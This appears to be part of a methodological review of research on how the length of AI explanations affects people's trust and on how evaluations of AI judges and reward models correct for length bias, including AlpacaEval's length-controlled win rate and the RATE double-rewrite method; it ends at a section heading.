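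The printed formula for AUC is another possible source of error because it gives no credit for ties. The bare statements came in only three wordings, so someone who knows nothing about the topics might give the same rating to every answer with "I am somewhat sure", producing many ties. The formula would then lower AUC more for the bare statements than for the long explanations.

But AUC was higher for the bare statements. If the researchers used the printed formula and the bare statements produced more ties, the true advantage of the bare statements was larger than 0.03. The error could hide a benefit of long explanations only if the long explanations produced more ties, for example because many people gave them the maximum rating.

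The findings are also more credible because the pattern held for three models from two companies, and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. If the extra content was useful but too technical for most readers, it had a better chance of helping on the trivia questions, because people are more likely to know something about general trivia than about college physics. Even on the trivia questions, ordinary explanations gave an AUC of only 0.593.

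These points make it unlikely that the longer explanations raised confidence by giving people better evidence. They don't show whether the added confidence came from the number of words or from reasons that sounded equally good for right and wrong answers.

### Experiments since then

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 used newer models, but none of those described here directly replicates the original. They use other tasks, and most measure whether people follow the AI's advice rather than how confident they are in it. Wu and colleagues came close to the original design, but they deliberately varied content.

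Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did nearly the reverse by keeping the length of GPT-4o's explanations roughly constant and varying how persuasive they were. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the case, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

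People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation (p = .03), but more persuasive language did not raise this further. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased people's willingness to follow wrong predictions at least as much as their willingness to follow right ones. Explanations did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones any more than in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, even though these participants had more to check the explanations against, since they had the relevant facts in front of them and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Again, the comparison is with no explanation rather than with a shorter one.

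#### A full chain of reasoning or a summary

Palod and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Besides the arguments described earlier, they tested DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers. One group saw the whole trace and another saw a summary by a different model.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
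| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Sensitivity was highest for the group that read the full trace. Compared with seeing only the answer, reading the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces push people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

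With such small groups, even the difference between the full trace and no explanation could be due to chance. If it is real, the participants' background may partly explain it. They had studied science at school, and the researchers chose them because they could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. People who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time judged 61.7% of the answers correctly with the full trace, 51.8% with the summary and 47.4% with the answer alone.

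A raw trace may also reveal more signs of a wrong answer than a polished explanation does. People rated the trace unhelpful in 43.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and two thirds of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Confused reasoning may have warned some readers that the answer was wrong. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

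#### One line of reasoning or three

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, compared two lengths of explanation. Their 752 participants decided whether to hire job candidates, with recommendations from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning, another saw extensive reasoning that reached the recommendation by three different routes, and a third saw a brief version, which was the same text cut off after the first route. This controlled the text more tightly than Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where the explanations were generated separately, because the extensive version contained everything in the brief one.

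For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This was the most important of the three factors, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have this information.

| How often the final decision agreed with the AI | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
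|---|---|---|---|
| Participants had the same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Participants also knew the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Readers agreed more when they saw some reasoning, but the effects of brief and extensive reasoning did not differ significantly. The two extra routes in the extensive version raised agreement by less than one percentage point, even though they added both words and arguments.

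The two experiments measured different things, so this result may not be a failure to reproduce the difference between long and short explanations. Participants here made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then only keep or reverse that decision. A longer text might raise someone's confidence from 70% to 80% without changing a yes-or-no decision. When people had the same information as the AI, agreement was also so high that it had little room to rise.

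The experiment bears on whether Steyvers and colleagues' participants failed to discriminate only because they knew too little. Chen and colleagues gave people exactly the information they needed to correct the AI, and all groups made better decisions once they had it. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, but by significantly less in the groups that saw brief reasoning (16.2 points) or extensive reasoning (15.0 points). Even people who had decisive information that the AI lacked were more likely to follow the AI when they could read its reasoning.

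## What can be learned when length was measured rather than assigned?

Steyvers et al. and Chen et al. set the length of each explanation. It takes less work to let a model write at any length, count the words afterwards, and compare how people judge the longer and shorter texts. But whatever made the model write more may also have affected people's judgements.

### Fifteen outputs sorted by length

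In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues measured length rather than assigning it. They asked 24 people who worked in fields such as finance and healthcare to judge whether 15 outputs from GPT-5 were correct. Each output answered a question adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. One question, for example, was whether a short quoted argument about free speech and democracy depended on a particular assumption. Each output gave step-by-step reasoning and ended with yes or no.

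Eight outputs were correct, and the researchers made the other seven wrong by planting an error in the conclusion. The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. Friedman and colleagues sorted them into short, medium and long thirds, and used a regression to estimate how often people judged each kind correctly. The table gives the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Length | Caught the error in a wrong output | Accepted a correct output |
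|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% (53% to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% (54% to 93%) |

People caught errors in medium outputs about twice as often as in short ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium length would work best. They suggest it may be a "sweet spot" that gives readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them. A rough calculation from the intervals gives p = .02 for the difference between medium and short wrong outputs, and p = .07 for medium and long. Converted to d′, sensitivity was about 1.0 for medium outputs, 0.3 for long ones and −0.1 for short ones, where people accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

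### Different lengths, different questions

Each question had only one output, so the short, medium and long outputs are about different questions. The test has five kinds of question, such as drawing inferences and evaluating arguments, and some kinds probably need more explanation than others. The medium outputs may have been about easier questions or had more obvious errors.

If the seven wrong outputs were spread evenly, each length group had two or three of them, so a single one could produce the peak. Suppose the medium group had two, and participants caught the first error 28% of the time, about as often as in the other groups, but caught the second 80% of the time because it was glaring. The medium group would then average 54%.

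Friedman and colleagues do not give the number of outputs in each cell of the table, and the 80% figure for long correct outputs may describe only one text. The estimates for medium and long correct outputs are almost equal, but the interval for the long ones is two and a half times as wide. That implies roughly a sixth as many judgements, which would fit one long correct output and five or six medium ones.

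The regression includes a random intercept for each question, which allows questions to differ in difficulty under the assumption that these differences are unrelated to length. This widens the confidence intervals to allow for the small number of questions. If the medium outputs went with easier questions, however, the assumption is false, and the regression still attributes the difference in difficulty to length, although Friedman and colleagues argue that the random intercept prevents this.

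A stricter method, explained in Hazlett and Wainstein's *Understanding, choosing, and unifying multilevel and fixed effect approaches* (2020), gives every group of observations its own freely varying intercept. Here each question would get its own intercept, and the method would compare only outputs that answer the same question. With only one output per question, it could not estimate an effect of length. It could if GPT-5 had answered each question several times at different lengths. That would control for the questions' difficulty, but the longer answers would probably still contain more reasons.

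Recruiting more people would not solve the problem either. When everyone responds to the same small set of materials, the chance of detecting a real effect typically stays below 100% however many people take part, according to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*. A study with 2,400 participants would measure very precisely how people judge these 15 outputs, but it would remain uncertain whether the results apply to other outputs.

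#### Errors that the reasoning gave away

Because the researchers planted the errors only in the conclusions, the reasoning before them still pointed to the right answer. Participants could catch an error by noticing the mismatch, without working out the answer themselves. Many noticed it, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

The reasoning was therefore evidence about whether the answer was right, and longer outputs contained more of it. A short output may have had too little reasoning for the switch to stand out, while a long one may have had so much that readers lost track of where it was heading. Either would help to explain the peak, but the first is an effect of content. The result may also not apply to models' own errors, because a model that gives a wrong answer often gives reasons that support it.

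Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs took longer to read, so they cannot tell whether the amount of information, the reading time or something like fatigue made the difference. Of these, only the amount of information is a confounder in a study of length. For future work, they propose outputs of fixed lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words, with the same information in each. This would mean assigning length, and would work only if a person or a language model can write such versions.

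### Taking length out with statistics

Researchers who cannot assign length often try to adjust for it. The best-known case comes from AlpacaEval, a test of AI models on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the tested model's response with that of a fixed baseline model. The *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response.

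The AlpacaEval judge favours long responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be as concise as possible, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking just by making its responses wordier.

Their remedy is a regression, which in simplified form is:

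log-odds of winning = m + φ × L + d

Here m is how much better the model is than the baseline, and d adjusts for how hard the instruction is. L is the difference in length between the two responses, squeezed into a range from −1 to 1 so that very large differences do not count for much more than large ones. The number φ is the judge's apparent preference for longer responses. The researchers calculate the *length-controlled win rate* by fitting the regression, setting L to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities. Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1, L is 0.6 and d is zero. The log-odds are then 0.2, a 55% chance of winning. With L at zero they are −0.4, a 40% chance, so the model would have lost more often than it won if its responses had been the same length as the baseline's.

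With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be brief or detailed. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Researchers still routinely use the measure. *SP^2DPO* (2026) treats it as the official way to score AlpacaEval 2.0. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports it beside the raw win rate when comparing training methods, and takes a larger gap between the two as a sign that a method relies less on length. Arena-Hard-v2, another test with an AI judge, has a similar built-in correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses that correction to check that a training method's advantage is not due to longer responses.

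The same technique works on human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the regression behind the site's rankings and found that length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the one for headings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for how long responses take to load.

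The main alternative to regression is matching, in which researchers compare only texts of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each response with a reference from its own band. Matching requires no formula for how preferences change with length, but it needs enough texts in every band, and texts with the same number of words can still differ in content.

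### What the adjustment removes

Suppose each reason in an explanation raises a reader's confidence by 10 points, padding has no effect, and every reason takes 30 words. Two AI systems produce these explanations:

| System | Words | Reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 60% |
| A | 60 | 2 | 70% |
| B | 60 | 2 | 70% |
| B | 90 | 3 | 80% |

Readers are 10 points more confident in System B on average, because it gives one more reason. A regression on system and word count fits these figures perfectly, with 10 points for every 30 words and no difference between the systems. Matching explanations by length also shows no difference between the systems, since the two 60-word explanations have the same rating.

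Both results are misleading. Because the regression leaves out the number of reasons, it attributes their whole effect to length, although 30 words of padding would have no effect. Adjusting for length removes System B's advantage, although its readers did get more reasons, which could not have been given without the extra words.

Adding the number of reasons to the regression does not help, because it rises in step with the word count and their effects cannot be separated. In this simple example, one padded explanation would be enough to separate them. If 60 words with only one reason also got 60%, the only fit for all five explanations would be 10 points per reason and none for words. Real texts vary less neatly, and researchers have to measure content as well as count words. If their measure misses some of the reasons, the regression attributes part of the effect of those reasons to length.

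Dubois and colleagues encountered the first error when they tested how someone might cheat. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected for responses with almost no content. Without a safeguard, the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the responses would have done far better at full length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

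#### When adjusting makes the estimate worse

Epidemiologists call the second error *over-adjustment*. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) defines over-adjustment bias as bias that grows when researchers adjust for a variable. It commonly happens when they want the total effect of a cause but adjust for a mediator, a step through which the cause works. Adjusting for a consequence of a mediator causes some of the same bias. In the example, the reasons mediate the system's effect on readers' confidence, and the word count is a consequence of the reasons.

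Over-adjustment can enlarge an estimated effect as well as shrink it. Smit and colleagues simulated data in which more education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking, which education makes less likely, increased the estimate to 13 points. The same could happen in studies of explanations. If the added reasons raise readers' confidence by 20 points but the extra length bores them and lowers it by 5, asking for more reasons raises confidence by 15 points in total. Holding length constant would give an estimate of 20.

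Whether an adjustment goes too far depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues wanted to compare models as if they wrote equally long responses, so it made sense to remove the influence of length. Researchers who want to know how a system's explanations affect its users should not adjust for length, while those who want to know the effect of length itself have to adjust for content.

Hu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the length-controlled rate can remove. They asked GPT-4 for brief responses, detailed responses, and responses that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows how often people and the AI judge preferred each kind to GPT-4's ordinary responses. Its last column shows how often people preferred each kind to references of similar length.

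| Responses | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable because it is so far from people's preferences in the first column. That comparison is not quite fair, because the rate is meant to show what the judge would prefer at equal length, and people may prefer longer responses too. The last column is a better standard because it compares responses of similar length. By that standard, the rate does reasonably well for the brief and the detailed responses but fails for the third kind. People still preferred those responses when length was similar, but the adjusted rate puts them no higher than ordinary ones. The regression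 seems to have removed some of the value of their content, unless the references, which GPT-4 wrote to a word limit, were unusually weak.

A low adjusted score can therefore be hard to interpret. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a model that scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, probably because its responses were about 200 characters longer than a similar model's and the length correction penalised them. Readers cannot tell from the score whether the extra text was filler.

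Training meant to stop a model from favouring long responses can also bias it against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models, which score responses while a language model is being trained. Developers had trained several of these reward models on data chosen to stop them from favouring long responses. One of these scored a correct solution above a wrong one in 81.2% of school arithmetic problems when the two were similar in length. The figure fell to 56.2% when a language model had expanded the correct solution to almost three times as many words. An older reward model without such training favoured long responses. It scored the correct solution higher about half the time when the lengths were similar, and 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was longer.

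Li and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment is limited because the analysis is observational and longer responses may also be better in substance, for instance when they work through the steps of a reasoning question. They say they hope to run randomised trials of length.

### Finding lengths worth testing

Measured lengths are most useful for showing the shape of a relationship. An experiment with one short and one long version can only show which does better. The outputs in Friedman and colleagues' study covered a range of lengths, and people caught the largest share of errors in those of medium length. If the study had compared only the short and long outputs, it would have found that people caught 25% and 31% of the errors, and the researchers might have concluded that length hardly matters.

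The form of the regression can hide such a peak. In the length-controlled win rate, a given model's chances can only rise or only fall as its responses get longer, so a judge who liked medium-length responses best would look almost indifferent to length. Researchers can look for a peak by sorting texts into several length bands, as Friedman and colleagues did, or by fitting a curve that can rise and then fall. Both methods need many more than 15 texts, but archives of votes on chatbot responses contain far more than that.

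The right length may also vary by question. Fein and colleagues point out that the length-controlled win rate fits its adjustment to all instructions together, so the adjustment may not hold for a particular one. An extra 100 words could help readers follow a physics problem but get in the way when they only need the name of a country's capital. Sorting existing texts by question type as well as length would suggest where to look for such differences.

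Existing data can also guide the spacing of the lengths in an experiment. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the total length of both responses, because 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) hardly matter in a response of 500 but double one of 20. By that reasoning, 40, 80 and 160 words are better than 50, 100 and 150, because each length is double the one before. These lengths cover nearly the same range as Friedman and colleagues' outputs, and the middle one is close to the outputs' median of 70. If every question appeared at all three lengths and people still caught the most errors at 80 words, easier questions could not be the reason.

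## Can a language model write versions that differ only in length?

Showing a question at 40, 80 and 160 words requires someone to write all three versions. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten peer reviews by hand, but a language model can rewrite thousands of texts. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Models can also write to a set length, at least on average. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers of 200 to 400 words, the answers averaged 355 words.

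The difficulty is that a model asked to change only the length usually changes other things too.

### What else a rewrite changes

One of these is how certain the text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and had another model judge which version expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Across all the study's tasks, most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Larger models also had this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of sentences from radiology reports, compared with 29.1% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

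Explicit instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced out. That would help a study that averages over many texts, but two in five texts would still be altered.

A rewrite can also reverse a claim. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded, without the "perhaps", that America was not ready.

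Some prompts call for new content. To lengthen solutions to arithmetic problems, Fein and colleagues told a model to add more explanation and context. This is a reasonable way to produce a wordy solution, but it adds content as well as length. *VoirDire* (2026) uses a stricter prompt to shorten text, instructing the model to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Shortening is also easier to check than lengthening, because an editor can see whether each deleted phrase added anything new.

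### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is a way to measure the effect of a text feature even though the rewrites are imperfect. Reber and colleagues developed it for reward models. For length, it works like this:

1. Take a short answer and ask a model to make it longer but change nothing else.
2. Ask the model to make the result shorter again, and change nothing else.
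3. Score the two rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
4. For answers that were long to begin with, shorten first and then lengthen, and again subtract the short rewrite's score from the long one's.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

If R is the reward model's score, the difference for each answer is:

short original: R(longer rewrite) − R(longer rewrite, shortened again)

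long original: R(shorter rewrite, lengthened again) − R(shorter rewrite)

Neither formula uses the original text's score. If GPT-4o corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both rewrites are free of typos, so the corrections cannot explain a difference between them.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o reworded it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o reworded the review to start with a vowel again. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that an initial vowel has no effect, while comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that it lowers the score by two points.

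#### The assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts:

R = f(length, features that rewriting leaves alone) + g(side effects)

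Both rewrites then have the same average value of g, and subtracting one score from the other leaves only f(long) − f(short).

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model may add a reason when it lengthens an explanation or cut one when it shortens it. Suppose that extra words raise the score by 1 point, an added reason raises it by 4, and general polish raises it by 5. The longer rewrite then scores 10 points above the short original. If the second rewrite removes the extra words and the added reason but keeps the polish, RATE gives a difference of 5 points. This is closer to the true length effect of 1 point, but the other 4 points come from the added reason.

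Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the instruction changes the feature under study. For length, the feature is whatever GPT-4o does when asked for a longer text. RATE removes the side effects that lengthening and shortening have in common, but not the effect of content that GPT-4o adds when lengthening a text and cuts when shortening it.

#### How much length bias is left?

Long answers get higher scores from reward models on average, but they may also be better in other ways, so Reber and colleagues call a simple comparison of average scores naive. They compared this method with RATE on film reviews and on answers from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The naive comparison gave much larger effects of length for every reward model they tested. They conclude that the length bias many people see in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

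The second rewrite can make a large difference. In the scores they publish for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, the longer text scored higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer text scored higher in only five cases, by 0.002 on average. Most of these scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17, so the first difference is substantial and the second is tiny. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they suggest that much of the change in score from a single rewrite is unrelated to length.

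### One explanation, claim by claim

Reber and colleagues also publish a complete example, an answer to why it feels good to shake your arms and legs after stretching. GPT-4o lengthened it from 71 words to 117, then shortened it to 56. The table compares the claims in the three versions.

| Subject of the claim | Original (71 words) | Longer (117 words) | Shortened again (56 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
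| Shaking after a stretch | A natural tendency | Same | Same |
| The stretch reflex | Another name for this tendency; web link | Same; web link | The cause of the shaking; no link |
| How nerves resist a stretch | Garbled: "by opposing muscles to contract" | They make the opposing muscles contract | Same as the longer version |
| Push and pull between muscles | Causes stress | Can cause stress or tension | Can cause tension |
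| What shaking does | Eases the stress | Helps to ease it | Helps to ease it |
| The result | You feel better | You tend to feel better | You feel better |

Both rewrites repair the garbled phrase and say that shaking "helps" where the original said that it eases the stress. These shared changes cancel when the rewrites are compared, as RATE requires.

Other changes make the two rewrites differ in more than length. Only the longer one has the hedge "tend to" and the link to a source. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the answers had a citation, so the missing link could make the shorter rewrite less convincing regardless of its length. The shorter rewrite also changes a statement of what the tendency is called into a statement of what causes it.

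The original scored 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the other rewrite 0.138. The longer rewrite scored 0.013 higher than the original but 0.011 lower than the other rewrite, so the apparent effect of length changes sign depending on the comparison. The comparisons also involve different changes in length, 46 words in one and 61 in the other, because GPT-4o did not return the text to its original length.

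All three versions also get the physiology wrong, because in a stretch reflex the stretched muscle itself contracts. The garbled phrase in the original might have made a careful reader suspicious, but both rewrites repair it and state the error fluently. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it can miss how readers respond to the rougher explanation they would actually have seen.

### Is it length or information?

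Hu and colleagues also used rewritten instructions to study machine judges, but they tried to explain the preference for length rather than remove it. They divide the quality of a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* is the probability that a judge accepts the response, which depends on things like consistency and politeness but not on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

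Hu and colleagues tested the two parts separately by having GPT-4 compare different kinds of responses with its own ordinary ones. When they copied each response three times, information mass stayed the same and the copies won less than half the time. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost, despite having about as much information mass as ordinary responses. Detailed responses had more information mass and beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length matters mainly because longer responses contain more information.

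The copied text is good evidence that GPT-4 does not reward word count alone. But three identical copies are an obvious defect, and a judge that penalises them may still favour subtler padding. The comparison of detailed and concise responses does not separate length from information, because the detailed responses were longer and contained more information.

#### What conditional entropy measures

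Hu and colleagues measure information mass by *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about one thing when another is known. For questions q and answers a, the standard definition is:

H = −Σ p(q, a) × log p(a | q)

Here p(q, a) is the probability of that question and answer occurring together, and p(a | q) is the probability of the answer given the question. By this definition, an answer that is harder to predict carries more information, but it is not necessarily more useful. In an explanation of the colliding carts, "the carts are green" would be harder to predict than "the carts stick together", but it has no bearing on their velocity. A false reason can also carry as much information as a true one.

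Hu and colleagues calculate the entropy with John von Neumann's formula, which other researchers have used to measure how varied language models' internal representations of text are. If it measures variety here too, that would explain why copying a text adds nothing. However, a paraphrase could add variety without adding a claim, and the measure doesn't account for what a particular reader already knows. It is therefore a poor measure of content and an even worse measure of diagnostic information.

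In Hu and colleagues' data, entropy alone does not explain the judge's preferences. As the average length of GPT-4's answers grew from 146 to 913 words, entropy rose by about a quarter. The answers' win rate rose from 20.7% to 71.2% at about 700 words, then fell to 67.0% for the longest answers, which had the highest entropy. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as less consistency, but they did not measure desirability separately here. Without such a measure, desirability could explain any result that entropy does not.

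### Checking that two versions say the same thing

A researcher who uses a model to write the long and short versions needs to show that the content stayed the same. One quick check, used in *VoirDire*, is to measure how many words the two versions share. This would catch a version that went off topic, but it could easily miss the error in the essay where Claude Haiku swapped the benefits and the drawbacks, because a reversed sentence can use nearly the same words. Four other checks are based on meaning.

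**Lists of claims.** Someone breaks each version into claims and matches them across versions, as in the table above. Belem and colleagues had a model do this for whole abstracts so that it could compare the certainty of matched claims. A list can miss the connections between claims. For example, two versions may both state that the carts stick together and that their velocities are equal, but only one may say that the first fact explains the second.

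Two versions mutually entail each other if each implies the other. Neither then contains a claim that the other rules out or leaves open. But a text implies everything that follows from it, including steps that the reader may not be able to work out. A short proof and one with every step written out can imply each other, yet a beginner may be able to follow only the longer one, so for that reader the added steps are content.

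In **blind ratings of argument strength**, each person rates one version without knowing that another exists, as Wood and colleagues' students did before the main experiment. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) reports that human raters tolerated synonyms and changes in word order but strongly penalised subtle changes in the facts. But length may also influence the ratings, so a longer version that has lost a good reason could still score the same as the shorter one. Judgements of this kind also vary a lot between people. When 129 people judged which of two texts sounded more certain, Belem and colleagues measured their agreement at about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

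An expert would notice that all three explanations of stretching misdescribe the reflex, and could say whether a change in wording affects the meaning. But experts read technical language easily, so they might accept "muscular fortification" as equivalent to "stronger muscles" and overlook that it makes the text harder for everyone else to read.

Asking another model to do the checking is cheaper. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two model judges gave the rewrites an average quality score above 9 out of 10. That average does not show which differences remain or whether a reader would notice them. It may be better to have models draft both versions and list their claims, then have people correct the mismatches. For the explanation of stretching, a person would restore the link and make the hedges the same, which takes a minute or two.

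### From machine judges to readers

Reber and colleagues studied reward models. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their tests with copied and irrelevant text. They also published results from 25 people in the technology industry, but not for those two tests. Neither study shows that length has little effect on people.

To apply RATE to people, researchers would replace the reward model's score with readers' average confidence that the answer is correct. They would need to include both right and wrong answers, to see whether readers' ability to tell them apart changes. Different people would have to read the two rewrites, because anyone who saw both could tell that the longer one says the same thing. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with people, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the effects of polish and length cannot simply add up for readers who are already close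 to that limit.

#### People prefer the shorter rewrite

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people texts made by RATE's procedure. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one, lengthen the answer and then shorten the longer version. Three online workers compared each pair of rewrites and chose the better one or declared a tie.

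People preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner (33.7%), but four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average. So these reward models still show some bias toward length even after a double rewrite. Individual human judgements were noisy, since the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three people made the same choice for only about 14 of the 89 pairs.

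The result seems to contradict the experiment with peer reviews, where padding raised ratings. One likely reason is that the evaluators of peer reviews saw only one version, while these workers saw both and could notice that the longer one was no more useful. The workers also had to justify their choice in writing, which may have made them think harder about what each answer said.

The pairs also differed in content and tone. GPT-4o was prompted to make the response longer and change nothing else, but the paper's example shows other changes. The ten-word sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol, and says that people "may" benefit. Because the longer version has more facts, more jargon and less certainty, someone who prefers the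 short sentence may be reacting to the jargon instead of the length.

The workers also gave only their preferences, not their confidence that an answer was right.

#### Trust in longer explanations

Maehigashi and Yamada, in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, come closer to measuring the right outcome. They varied the length of an AI's explanations in Japanese while people chose between routes. Explanations of 100 and 300 characters both raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, with no significant difference between them. In a second experiment, people accepted the AI's advice more with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Fifty Japanese characters make about one sentence, which leaves little room for the reasons that fit into 1,000, so the extra content could explain the higher acceptance. Choosing a route is also partly a matter of taste,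 so it is hard to tell whether people were accepting better advice or just accepting advice more often.

In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about four health topics, and some could have it make its answers shorter or longer. The experiment assigned who could customise the answers, but not how long the answers were. Any gain in credibility could therefore come from having control over the answer, and people who asked for a longer answer may have wanted more information rather than more words.

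## Is it a mistake to treat length as a sign of accuracy?

Treating length as a sign of accuracy is not always a mistake. Readers who cannot check an answer have good reason to rely on length if right answers come with long explanations more often than wrong answers do.

### When a cue is sound

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a long explanation should change a reader's mind:

odds that the answer is right, after seeing a long explanation = odds beforehand × (share of correct answers with long explanations / share of wrong answers with long explanations)

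Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The table shows how likely its answers are to be right for three ratios.

| Correct answers with a long explanation | Wrong answers with a long explanation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, long explanation | Chance of being right, short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
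| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 50% | 69% |

With a ratio of 1.5, readers should be 19 points more confident when the explanation is long. At a ratio of 1 they should ignore length, and below 1 they should trust short explanations more.

Readers can also rely too much on a valid cue. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 justifies raising confidence from 60% to 69%, but not to 90%. Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a model writes more about hard questions, and a reader can already see that a question is hard, the reader should use the ratio for equally hard questions. Likewise, a reader who has weighed the reasons in an explanation should count its length as further evidence only if length still predicts accuracy among explanations with equally good reasons.

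### Why length is useless in a balanced experiment

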